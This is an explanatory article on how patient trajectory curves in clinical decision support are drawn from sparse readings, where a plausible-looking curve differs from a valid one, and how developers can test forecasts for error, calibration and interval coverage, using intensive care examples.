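# Plausible-looking patient trajectories in clinical decision support: how to tell whether they are valid and whether they help

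## What a patient trajectory shows and what clinicians do with it

A patient trajectory is the measured, estimated or predicted course of a patient's state over time. Clinical decision support systems, the software that gives clinicians information or advice about individual patients, can show a trajectory as a line on a chart, such as blood pressure over the past day with a prediction for the next twelve hours. Much of the research comes from intensive care, where monitors record vital signs around the clock and staff adjust treatment by the hour. The models that estimate or predict trajectories learn from the records of earlier patients, and some also show what might happen under a treatment the patient has not yet received.

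Because all these lines can appear on the same axes, a reader may trust a model's estimate as much as a monitor reading. Readers need to know what each line represents before they can judge the display.

### One patient, five kinds of line

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, describe an intensive care patient with septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The patient's target mean blood pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, was 65 to 85 mmHg. The organs may get too little blood if the pressure falls below that range, while a pressure above it probably means the patient is getting too much treatment. The usual drug is a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

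The patient's blood pressure was fluctuating below the target. The researchers' model, GITO, predicted its course over 12 hours under four options. With no treatment, the pressure was predicted to recover gradually towards the target range. With a vasopressor, it would recover faster but eventually exceed the upper limit. Ventilation alone would improve it moderately, and the two treatments together would raise it the most. A language model then wrote a short rationale and assigned preferences of 40% to the vasopressor, 30% to no treatment, 20% to ventilation and 10% to both. The treating clinicians chose not to escalate the vasopressor, and the pressure stabilized.

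Zhang and colleagues plotted the measured pressure and the four what-if curves. Other systems would add other lines for the same patient.

| Line | What it would show for this patient | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured values | Mean blood pressure up to now | A second, better measurement |
| Estimated past course | Pressure between readings, or a severity of illness that the model infers from several signs | Readings the model did not have; for a quantity nobody can measure, only indirect evidence |
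| Forecast trajectory | Pressure over the next 12 hours if care continues as it usually does | The pressure that follows, if care did continue that way |
| What-if trajectory | Pressure over the next 12 hours with a vasopressor, or without one | For the treatment given, the pressure that follows; for the others, nothing that happens to this patient |
| Risk curve | Probability of death, recalculated every hour | Death rates among many patients with similar predictions |

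The forecast and the no-treatment curve are easy to confuse. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate forecasting under observed care from estimating what other treatments would do in their review of the field, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*. If staff usually start a vasopressor when blood pressure falls below 65, the data include the recoveries that follow, and the forecast for a patient at 60 may well slope upwards. It would be a mistake for a clinician to withhold the drug because of that forecast, which slopes upwards partly because such patients usually receive the drug.

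The risk curve plots a probability, not the patient's physical state. It can drop from 30% to 20% because the patient improved, or because a reassuring laboratory result came back for blood drawn two hours earlier. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting a risk that varies over time from modelling the course of the illness.

Some estimated courses are even further from anything a nurse could check. *TrajSurv* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) condenses a patient's record into a latent state, a set of numbers that nobody measures directly, and follows that state over time. Training places patients with similar severity scores and similar trends close together, which ties the state's path to clinical practice, but the path is still a summary inside the model.

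What-if displays can also be retrospective. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) examines how a septic patient who did badly might have fared had a limited number of treatment decisions been different. Its chart shows the observed course in black and 200 sampled alternatives in colour, with dotted lines for the normal range of each vital sign. As more changes are permitted, more of the alternatives return to normal. Showing 200 paths at least makes it clear that the model does not yield a single answer.

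The literature often calls a what-if trajectory a counterfactual trajectory, but the term has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) uses it for a series of edits to a model's inputs that change its prediction. For one patient, six edits lower the predicted probability of sepsis from 0.9998 to 0.47. They include lowering the minimum temperature from 37.6 to 31.3 °C, making the blood more acidic, and raising the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air to 1.0095, which is more than pure oxygen. No clinician would want to make these changes in a patient. They are a counterfactual explanation, a changed input that would make the model give a different output, and they provide information only about the model.

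### How clinicians reason with stories

Doctors reason from effect to cause. Montgomery (2009), in *Thinking about Thinking*, calls this a narrative process in which the physician compares the order in which a patient's signs and symptoms appeared with the "plots" of various diseases. Researchers in medical education call these stored plots illness scripts. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* lists their usual parts: the conditions that make a disease likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the consequences. A script for septic shock might start with an infection in a frail patient, followed by widening blood vessels and a fall in blood pressure that reverses once treatment works.

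Scripts save effort because they create expectations. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman who holds the left side of her head and reports a headache that started slowly. Her physician thinks of migraine, asks a few questions that confirm it, and may then assume, without asking, that sleep relieves the pain. An unexpected fever would bring a brain abscess to mind and make the physician slow down. Physicians therefore scrutinize details that don't fit the script but may not check the ones they expect.

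Intensive care staff describe their work in much the same terms. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven doctors and nurses, none of them consultants, at a hospital in Bristol. One doctor said of the data, "it's all about the trend". A nurse explained that staff hesitate to discharge a patient who has already come back to intensive care three or four times, even with vital signs that would be good enough to discharge someone recovering from a first operation.

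A continuous curve suits this way of thinking. It puts events in order, and its slope suggests what comes next. If the chart also marks when a drug was started, the clinician sees a possible cause. With a table of the same readings, the clinician would have to make these connections. The curve can also hide gaps between readings, since two readings taken four hours apart become one smooth rise.

Some evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that coherence of this kind raises confidence. Jury researchers hold that jurors arrange testimony into a story and pick the verdict that fits it best. According to *Diverging Decisions*, mock jurors who received the evidence as a chronological narrative made decisions that were stronger and more in line with the evidence than did those who received it sorted by legal issue. However, repeating a statement makes people more confident in it whether or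 not it is true, and *The illusory certainty* argues that loosely related knowledge has the same effect if it is coherent. For example, someone who knows that California has large birds of prey, and that condors are large, will readily accept the false claim that the California condor is the largest bird of prey in the world (the Andean condor is larger).

The best evidence among physicians is indirect. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) showed 74 Swiss physicians short videos of an actor presenting with one or two diseases. For correct diagnoses in the two-disease cases, average confidence was 0.78 when the diseases were causally related, such as multiple sclerosis and depression, and 0.61 when they were not. A causal link may make physicians more confident in a pair of diagnoses. But the researchers point out that unrelated pairs may be rarer, in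 which case lower confidence is reasonable. Confidence was also 0.76 for one of the three unrelated pairs. The emergency residents in the study saw only unrelated pairs, so the two averages come from somewhat different groups of physicians.

Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, tested something closer to a forecast. They asked 215 physicians to estimate the probability of outcomes that required two steps, such as a baby in an awkward position turning during labour and a vaginal delivery then succeeding. Both steps together cannot be more likely than either one alone, yet 78.1% of the physicians gave estimates that broke this rule. Asking about the separate steps first did not significantly reduce the error. The researchers attribute the error to weak numeracy rather than the appeal of a good story, which seems right given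 how the questions were set. It still matters for trajectories because a 12-hour curve is a long series of steps. Pressure may be quite likely to be back in range at hour twelve but much less likely to follow the drawn path there.

None of these experiments used a patient trajectory. They give reason to expect that a smooth, well-ordered curve will raise a clinician's confidence, but do not show by how much.

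### Plausibility, validity, faithfulness and usefulness

Custers (2019), in *Theories of truth and teaching clinical reasoning and problem solving*, distinguishes two standards for a clinical judgement: whether it is coherent and whether it matches the facts. For example, a patient named Mary has an excellent appetite but has lost weight. These statements seem inconsistent until someone adds that she has an overactive thyroid, which makes the account coherent. A blood test is still needed to find out whether her thyroid is in fact overactive. Custers adds that quite a few questionable medical practices are easy to defend by reasoning but have no empirical support.

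The same split applies to a curve. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person, and its *validity* is whether it is correct for the claim someone makes with it. GITO's vasopressor curve looks right because any intensive care doctor expects a vasopressor to raise blood pressure, but it would look just as right if the true rise were half as large. A valid curve can also look implausible. A clinician trained to treat shock promptly might distrust a curve in which the pressure recovers without treatment, yet this patient's pressure recovered without escalation. (That is one patient, and declining to escalate a drug is not necessarily the same as giving nothing.) A curve can also be a valid forecast but a poor guide to what a drug would do, because the reasons for giving the drug also affect the outcome.

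*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines the *faithfulness* of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If GITO relied heavily on respiratory rate, a chart that scores respiratory rate highly is faithful even if the predicted pressure is off by 20 mmHg. Fluent text needs particular care. The summary of the language model's rationale that Zhang and colleagues printed lists overshooting the target as a risk of combined therapy only, although the vasopressor curve also ended above the range. Someone who read only the text would have missed a reason for caution about vasopressors, the option the model ranked first.

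*Usefulness* is whether clinicians decide better, or patients fare better, with the display than without it. A perfectly accurate forecast is useless if it arrives after the team has acted, while an odd dip in a wrong forecast can occasionally help by prompting a nurse to check the sensor. Researchers disagree about how much usefulness depends on faithfulness. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations must be highly faithful to be useful, but acknowledges that other researchers accept approximate ones for particular users and tasks.

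Three further terms describe what people do with the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect contrary evidence. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, as when a team starts a vasopressor based on a mistaken curve. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right.

### The dispute over readable trajectories

Supporters of trajectory displays make two main claims. The first is that experts can check a model whose workings they can see. Zeng and colleagues split their model into two stages so that a reader can inspect each separately. One stage turns changes in the patient's measurements into a path, and the other predicts survival from that path. The second claim is that trajectories show changes that single values can hide. Zeng and colleagues give the example of creatinine, a waste product in the blood whose rate of rise helps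 to define acute kidney injury. The Bristol clinicians would probably agree. One doctor told Clark and colleagues that everyone misses things in the data, and participants thought an AI system might highlight what they had overlooked. On this view plausibility is a merit, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes it among the properties an explanation should have because it helps people to accept and interpret what they see.

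Critics reply that acceptance is the problem. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) collects warnings that judging whether an explanation "looks reasonable" does not test whether it is correct, and that human judges are prone to confirmation bias. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) observes that what looks reasonable also varies with the viewer's knowledge and prejudices. Designers who want clinicians to adopt a tool have a motive to make its output agreeable, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) suggests that people may trust simpler explanations more than likelier ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people want to understand how a system reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the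 decision was correct.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) seeks explanations that leave out technical detail without misstating what remains. These would reduce clutter but would not help a clinician recognise a wrong curve.

Expert inspection can catch errors, as the supporters say, but it catches some kinds much better than others. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that an unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the method that produced the explanation, and script theory predicts that experts will pause when something doesn't fit the pattern they expect. Experts also have information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks. If GITO had shown the septic patient's blood pressure falling after a vasopressor, any intensive care doctor would have questioned it. But doctors would probably have accepted a curve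 that rose as expected and ended 10 mmHg too high, and with an upper limit of 85 mmHg, an error of that size could change the treatment.

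## Finding out how the curve was drawn

Most of a patient trajectory lies between measurements. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (Kidger, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) used records from 40,335 intensive care stays, in which 34 quantities, such as breathing rate and creatinine, could be recorded every hour. Only 10.3% of those values were recorded. A display that draws unbroken lines from data like these has to fill in the rest, and different methods can give different curves for the same patient. A clinician who wants to know whether a curve could be off by 10 mmHg should therefore first find out which parts of it are based on measurements.

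### Filling the gaps by rule

A hypothetical patient on a general ward has a mean blood pressure of 72 mmHg at hour 0 and 70 at hour 6. At hour 3 the pressure drops briefly to 50, which is dangerously low, but nobody takes a reading.

Statisticians call filling in missing values *imputation*, and the simplest rule is to carry the last value forward. The line stays flat at 72 until hour 6, then steps down to 70. A reader who sees a long flat stretch will probably suspect that no one measured anything. *Linear interpolation* joins the two readings with a straight line, which passes through 71 at hour 3. A *spline* joins readings with curved pieces that meet without corners, so its shape between two readings also depends on earlier and later ones. If this patient's pressure was 78 six hours before the first reading, a natural cubic spline, which keeps both slope and curvature continuous, gives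 70.6 at hour 3.

All three lines miss the dip by more than 20 mmHg. A more sophisticated formula would not help, since readings of 72 and 70 are as consistent with a brief collapse as with a steady pressure. Only other evidence, such as a jump in heart rate at hour 3, could reveal the dip.

A new reading can also change a spline's values at earlier times. Suppose the patient then receives a vasopressor and the reading at hour 12 is 90. The natural cubic spline now passes through 69.1 at hour 3 and reaches a low of 68.7 shortly after hour 4, below both neighbouring readings. It still misses the real fall, and the small dip it now shows comes entirely from the later rise.

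Morrill, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks*, point out that changing one reading slightly alters the whole of a natural cubic spline, including the part before that reading, which makes it unsuitable for live prediction. *Benchmarking Continuous Time Models for Predicting Multiple Sclerosis Progression* (2023) calls this kind of spline "not physically plausible" because it uses the whole series. A chart of an old case may therefore look better than it would have at the bedside, because later readings helped shape the curve. Morrill and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is a different cubic spline that uses only one reading ahead (it gives 70.5 at hour 3). The other holds each value until a new one arrives, so it never uses later readings.

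Some systems lose information before they draw anything. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) average all the readings of a quantity within each six-hour window. If a nurse had measured our septic patient's blood pressure every hour and recorded 72, 70, 68, 50, 69 and 71, the average would be 66.7, above the 65 mmHg that the doctors wanted to maintain, and the drop to 50 would be lost. Where a window has no reading, they enter a zero, which on their standardized scale is the average of the recorded values, along with a flag that marks the value as missing. That is reasonable for a model that receives the flag, but a chart that plotted the zeros without it would show the patient as average wherever nobody had taken a reading.

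### Learning a rate of change

Other systems learn from earlier patients how a patient's state tends to change. The best-known version is the neural ODE, which Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which something changes, and here a neural network supplies the rate:

dz/dt = f(z, t)

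In this equation z is the latent state, t is time and f is the network. Starting from an estimate of the patient's current state, a program called a solver moves forward in small steps. The simplest solver multiplies the rate by a short interval h and adds the result to the state, so that z(t + h) = z(t) + h × f(z(t), t). A *readout*, usually a second network g, then turns the latent state into something a clinician would recognise:

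predicted pressure at time t = g(z(t))

Training adjusts both networks so that the predicted values come close to the readings of earlier patients. The method assumes that, between readings, the state never jumps and its rate of change depends only on the current state and the time. The curve will therefore be continuous even if the patient's pressure changed abruptly.

Chen and colleagues' model for time series leaves t out of f, which makes the equation *autonomous*. Any single state then fixes the entire path, forwards and backwards. It also means that the state can keep moving when no new evidence arrives. Take a toy version with one number, in which the model has learned that pressure closes a tenth of its distance to 80 mmHg each hour:

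dp/dt = 0.1 × (80 − p)

If the last reading was 60, the line reaches 69 after six hours and 74 after twelve, although nobody has measured the pressure again. The chart shows the typical recovery of earlier patients, and this patient may still be at 60.

Kidger and colleagues note that a plain neural ODE has no mechanism for adjusting the path to later readings. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud, 2019) offers two remedies. One is the ODE-RNN, in which the state follows the equation between readings and another network updates it at each reading. If our toy patient's pressure turned out to be 58 at hour 6, the line would jump from 69 to somewhere near 58. The jump is a useful warning because it shows roughly how far the line had strayed. *Cubic Spline Smoothing Compensation for Irregularly Sampled Sequences* (2020) treats these jumps as a problem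 and smooths them away, which makes the chart more attractive but removes the warning.

Rubanova and colleagues' other model, the latent ODE, processes the record from the last reading to the first to estimate the patient's initial state. It then draws the whole curve from that estimate. A new reading can therefore shift the curve everywhere, including in hours the clinician has already looked at.

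Kidger and colleagues' own solution is the neural *controlled* differential equation, or CDE:

dz = f(z) dX

X is a path through the readings, with time as one of its components. The latent state moves as X moves, so new readings change its course without a jump. But X needs a value at every moment, so the developer has to interpolate between readings before the model can run. For the ward patient, a straight-line X falls by a third of a mmHg per hour from hour 0 to hour 6, and the dip to 50 never enters the model. Although the model is sophisticated, its latent path rests on the same guess as the ruler-drawn line. Zeng and colleagues' TrajSurv is a model of this type that interpolates with cubic splines.

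Kidger and colleagues also included a running count of measurements in X, because doctors may measure patients more often when they think them at greater risk. They used the first 72 hours of each stay to predict sepsis and scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Including the count raised the AUC from 0.776 to 0.880. A clinician should know whether a displayed curve uses this information, because the curve could then bend when worried staff order more tests, even if the results are unremarkable. The clinician might mistake the bend for independent confirmation that the staff were right to worry.

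Interpolation can also enter through training. Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, assume that a patient's state changes continuously but is recorded only at scattered times. For each training patient, they draw a path through the latent states at several visits, using either cubic splines or a Gaussian process (a statistical method for drawing random curves through known points). The network then learns to reproduce the slope of that path, so the rate of change it learns for a patient is partly that of an interpolated curve. The clinical datasets covered more than a million patients, but this does not fill the gaps in any one patient's record.

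A large dataset contains some patients whose pressure staff happened to measure during a dip, and a model can learn from them that dips occur. It may still leave a dip out of its curve, because training that penalizes squared errors pushes predictions towards the average outcome. If one patient in ten falls to 50 at hour 3, the other nine are at 71, and nothing in their earlier records distinguishes them, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 68.9, which none of them had.

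One way around this is to draw many paths. Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, add a random term to the equation:

dz = μ(z, u) dt + σ(z, u) dW

Here u is the treatment, μ is the expected direction of change, and σ sets the size of the random disturbances, which follow W, a continuous random walk. Each run of the model gives a different path, and the spread of the paths indicates the uncertainty in the model's predictions. Aslanimoghanloo and colleagues tested the approach on data that included 12,000 intensive care patients.

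The equation assumes that patients vary unpredictably between readings, which is more realistic than a single line. How much they vary depends on σ. Suppose the random walk typically moves the ward patient's pressure by 4 mmHg in an hour, and every path must pass through 72 at hour 0 and 70 at hour 6. About 95% of the paths would then lie between 61 and 81 at hour 3. The true value of 50 would be well outside this band, yet a clinician might find the band more reassuring than a single line.

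Details of the update rule can matter as much as the type of model. Lee and colleagues predict the next latent state by multiplying the most recent change by a matrix that depends on the patient's state and medications, then adding the result to the current state. If the latent state did not change between the last two windows, the product is zero, and the model predicts no change in the next window whatever drugs the patient receives. A flat predicted line after a drug could therefore simply reflect that the patient was stable beforehand.

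### Maps of latent states

Some displays show the latent state as a dot that moves across a two-dimensional map, perhaps with a region for patients who died. Lee and colleagues use 128 numbers for each latent state, as does *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026), so a map has to reduce 128 dimensions to two and cannot preserve every distance. For example, it cannot correctly show four patients who all differ equally from one another, because at most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. Two dots that nearly touch may belong to patients who differ greatly in a dimension that the map leaves out.

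Distances between latent states can mislead even before anyone reduces them to two dimensions. Zeng and colleagues warn that the distance between states at two different times may reflect a real difference in the patient or only drift over time. Their training method deliberately allows states that are far apart in time to separate, even when the patient's condition is similar. A stable patient's position on such a map could therefore shift considerably during a hospital stay.

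Lee and colleagues translate their model's predicted latent states back into clinical measurements and check those, as well as comparing the predicted states with the latent states the model later computes from real data. They do both because agreement between the latent states doesn't by itself show that the predictions match what staff would measure. Someone reading a map can ask for the same translation. If the dot turns towards the region where patients died, the display should be able to show the blood pressure, creatinine and other values that moved it.

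### When a smooth line is reasonable

Researchers often choose smooth methods for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Morrill and colleagues wanted smooth paths partly because solvers process them faster. On air pollution data from Beijing, their four ways of joining the points gave almost the same prediction error, but the path that holds each value until the next one needed about 16,300 evaluations of the network per round of training, compared with 4,600 for the natural cubic spline. On recordings of pen strokes, the natural cubic spline again required the least computation, but the model identified only 84% of the characters correctly, compared with 98% to 99% with the other paths. The Alzheimer's model is trained with a small penalty on unnecessarily fast changes in the latent state, so if its curves look calm, the penalty is one of the reasons.

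Smoothing averages away some of the error in individual readings, such as the error caused when a patient moves during a blood pressure measurement, because the curve can pass near the readings instead of through them. The mean of four independent readings, for example, has half the random error of one. An interpolated line goes through every reading, so it keeps these errors.

Some processes change slowly. *Conditional Neural ODE for Longitudinal Parkinson's Disease Progression Forecasting* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) models changes in the shape of the brain from scans taken an average of 1.11 years apart. The cortex is very unlikely to thin and recover between two scans, so a smooth line is a much better guess here than it is for blood pressure. But 111 of the 161 patients had only two scans. Two points cannot show whether decline is speeding up or slowing down, so any bend in those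 patients' curves must come from the model and from other patients' data. The model also shifts and stretches each patient's time axis to fit a shared course of disease, so a reader of such a chart should check whether the horizontal axis still shows calendar time.

Many illnesses do not progress smoothly, so a smooth curve can misrepresent them. Feng and colleagues list relapses, remissions and periods of apparent dormancy that end in sudden deterioration. Medical care also causes abrupt changes, because staff often act when a value crosses a fixed limit.

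*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports traces of such limits in death rates. The researchers began with pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s and estimated how the risk of death varied with each measurement, after adjusting for the other recorded risk factors. Their model adds up a separate curve for each measurement, built from decision trees, which can represent sudden steps. To test each step, they compared how well the curve fitted the observed deaths with the step and with a straight slope in its place.

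The risk of death rose abruptly as systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, fell below 80 mmHg. Lengerich and colleagues think untreated risk is unlikely to jump at a round number, and infer that doctors were treating patients differently above and below it. Their simulations support this inference. The risk curve jumped at a badly placed threshold when simulated doctors followed it strictly, and had a hump instead when they followed it loosely.

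A hump of this kind appeared in newer data from intensive care at a Boston hospital. Patients with creatinine between 3 and 5 mg/dL had the highest risk of death, above even that of patients with worse values. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL, which suggests that the sickest patients did better because they received more treatment. Lengerich and colleagues see an opportunity to treat more patients in the 3 to 5 range, though they acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish the cause. They also warn that some jumps may come from sparse data, and they refitted the model on resampled data to see which jumps remained.

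They explain that they used trees because smoother models, such as splines and neural networks, miss such discontinuities. Their curves plot risk against a measurement, not time, so they are not patient trajectories, but the same problem affects curves of predicted risk over time. If a patient's systolic pressure drifts from 84 to 78 overnight and the records contain a real jump in risk at 80, the predicted risk should step up when the pressure crosses 80. A smooth model would spread the increase over a wider range of pressures, and the clinician would see a gradual rise with no sign of a treatment rule.

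Lengerich and colleagues, however, expect the underlying risk to be smooth and attribute the steps to care. A smooth curve might therefore describe the disease quite well but hide the effect of what the hospital did about it. Anyone who wants to know how such patients fared needs to see the steps.

### Questions for the developer

A reviewer can start by asking for a plot of the raw readings. The developer should be able to show every reading at the time staff took it, on the same axes as the curve. If the system averages readings over a window, the reviewer can also ask for the window's length and the lowest and highest values in it. For the hourly readings above, showing the minimum of 50 next to the average of 66.7 would have revealed the dip.

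The next thing to find out is what fills the gaps. It may be a fixed rule or a model that learned from other patients, and either may use readings from after the moment shown. For an old case, it helps to see the curve as it stood at the time, before the later readings came in. It also helps to know what the line does if nobody measures anything for twelve hours. If it recovers without new readings, as the toy patient's does, the recovery is no reason for reassurance.

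Finally, developers can redraw the curve with another smoothing method without much trouble and see what changes. *RealDiffFusionNet* (2025), a paper on modelling disease progression, tested two interpolation schemes and also replaced the model's differential equation with values carried forward. Features that appear under only one method probably come from that method. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the three rules for the ward patient gave similar values (72, 71 and 70.6) and were all wrong. For a better test, the developer can take patients whose blood pressure was monitored continuously, keep only one reading every six hours, redraw the curves and count how many of the real falls below 65 mmHg have disappeared.

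## Checking the forecast against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the next readings, unlike an estimate of a past blood pressure that staff didn't measure. Developers usually check forecasts on old records, by giving the model only the data up to a chosen time and comparing its forecast with what followed. The staff treating those patients hadn't seen the forecast, so it couldn't have changed their decisions. When staff do see a forecast, they may act on a predicted fall in blood pressure and prevent it, and a good forecast then counts as an error.

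A forecast for one patient can be right or wrong by chance, whether the model is good or poor, so the checks need many patients. The choice of patients matters as much as the choice of measure.

### Choosing the test patients

A model must be tested on patients it was not trained on. In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put all of a patient's hospital stays in either the training set or the test set, because a model could otherwise benefit from having seen an earlier stay. But if both sets come from one hospital and the same years, the same doctors treated both groups of patients under the same rules. Patients from a later period or another hospital provide a harder test that is closer to real use.

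A model's forecasts can become less accurate over time because patients and practice change. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found that calibration often seemed to worsen over 12 to 36 months. A model can also do worse at a different hospital, as did one cited in *Clin-JEPA* that had learned from a single hospital's records. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert threshold that failed completely in a second group of patients, even though the model still ranked patients well and its probabilities were still accurate. External or multicentre validation is rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of AI in health care, found it in only 15 of the records it reviewed (5.5%).

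Results from several hospital databases do not necessarily fill this gap. Lee and colleagues report results for three databases, but each also supplied training patients, and they acknowledge that their evaluation limits what they can claim about other institutions.

The developer must also hide from the model whatever staff could not have known at the time. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) starts each forecast at noon and removes the results of blood tests drawn before noon but reported after it. Mu and colleagues, however, give their model the patient's diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay, so its scores come from an easier task than the one a clinician faces on day one.

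### Error at each horizon

The *horizon* is how far in advance a forecast is made. The simplest measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between forecast and reading, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If three patients' pressures at hour 12 are 5, 10 and 15 mmHg away from their forecasts, the mean absolute error is 10 mmHg.

That number means little without a baseline. For blood pressure, an obvious baseline is "no change", which repeats the last reading. Suppose a model's mean absolute error is 4 mmHg at one hour, 7 at six hours and 9 at twelve, while the errors for "no change" are 3, 8 and 12. The model's error is a quarter smaller at twelve hours and lower on average (6.7 against 7.7), but the average hides the fact that at one hour a nurse would do better to assume the pressure will stay the same.

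Lee and colleagues found much the same pattern when they scored forecasts for 0–6, 6–12, 12–24 and 24–48 hours ahead. Repeating the last value did comparatively well at short horizons and lost its advantage at longer ones. They gave every method only two six-hour windows of history, which may have put models that benefit from longer records at a disadvantage.

The group of patients used to measure error also changes as the forecast horizon lengthens. Lee and colleagues could score a forecast only where staff had taken a reading. A patient who dies at hour 20 or goes home at hour 30 therefore contributes nothing to the error at hour 48. Developers should report how many patients remain at each horizon and what happened to the others.

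### Calibration at each time

Some forecasts give a probability, such as a 20% chance that mean pressure will be below 65 mmHg at hour 12. The forecast is calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients who receive that prediction have a pressure below 65 at that hour. Each horizon needs its own check, because a model can be well calibrated at hour 1 and greatly underestimate the risk at hour 12.

A common summary is the *observed-to-expected ratio*, the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. It should be close to 1, but a ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk and another 100 a 30% risk, it predicts 40 events. If 20 occur in each group, the ratio is exactly 1, even though both predictions were wrong. The *expected calibration error* avoids this by averaging the size of the gap between predicted and observed rates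 across groups of similar predictions, which gives 10 percentage points in this example. Lee and colleagues calculated it for forecasts of one to ten steps and found that it generally grew with the number of steps.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but a clinician couldn't use it to identify who was in danger.

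### Coverage of uncertainty intervals

Many displays surround the forecast with a shaded band. If the developer calls it a 90% interval, it should contain the real value for about 90% of patients. The 90% is the *nominal* coverage, and the share of patients whose real values fall inside is the *empirical* coverage. For a model that can draw many possible futures, the calculation is short:

1. Draw a large number of futures for each test patient, such as 256.
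2. Sort the simulated pressures at hour 12 and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, which bound the 90% interval.
3. Check whether the patient's real pressure at hour 12 lies between them.
4. Divide the number of patients for whom it does by the number of patients with a reading.

If the interval contains the real pressure for 150 of 200 patients, its empirical coverage is 75%, which means it is too narrow if it was meant to cover more. A very wide interval would easily reach the intended coverage, so the developer should report the width as well.

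Coverage can also be good overall but poor where it matters most. Suppose 180 of the 200 patients are stable and 20 deteriorate. If the band contains the real pressure for 171 of the stable patients but only 9 of those who deteriorate, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the band misses for 11 of the 20 patients who deteriorate.

The band is also easy to misread, because 90% coverage at each hour does not mean that 90% of patients stay inside it throughout. A different 10% can fall outside each hour. If misses were independent, only 28% of patients would stay inside for all twelve hours. Real misses tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true share would be higher, but it could still be well below 90%.

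### When the best average forecast misleads

Suppose that many earlier patients resembled the septic patient, with a mean pressure of 62 mmHg and a target range of 65 to 85. Twelve hours later, half of them had recovered to about 80 and half had fallen to about 50. Nothing in their records at the start distinguished the two groups. If a model must forecast a single value c, its average squared error is:

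½ × (80 − c)² + ½ × (50 − c)² = (c − 65)² + 225

The error is smallest when c is 65, so a model trained to minimise squared error will predict a gentle rise from 62 to 65, which is just inside the target range. As with the missed dip at hour 3, the average is a value no patient had. A clinician would see a patient slowly getting better, but half of the patients did much better than the forecast and the other half were in serious danger.

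The usual scores would not reveal the problem. A forecast of 80 would be right for half the patients, but its average squared error is 450, twice that of the curve that is right for none of them. Mean absolute error can't distinguish them either, because every forecast between 50 and 80 scores 15 mmHg. Comparing the model with a "no change" forecast gives a hint. Repeating the last reading, 62, gives an average squared error of 234, so the model is only slightly better.

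Sampled futures can show a split that the average hides. If a model has learned the split, eleven of twenty draws might end near 80 and nine near 50. The clinician can then see two likely outcomes and a roughly even chance that the patient will end below the target. Replacing the twenty paths with a band from 50 to 80 and a line through the middle would hide the split again.

Drawing samples only helps if the model can represent two separate outcomes. Some models predict an average and a bell-shaped spread around it. If the average were 65 and the standard deviation 15, most sampled futures would end in the middle, where no real patient did. The 90% interval would run from about 40 to 90 and contain every patient, so the model would look merely cautious. But the 50% interval, from about 55 to 75, would contain almost no patients. This is a good reason to check coverage at several levels,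 as Akagi and colleagues did with 21 levels from 0% to 100%.

### Timelines built one event at a time

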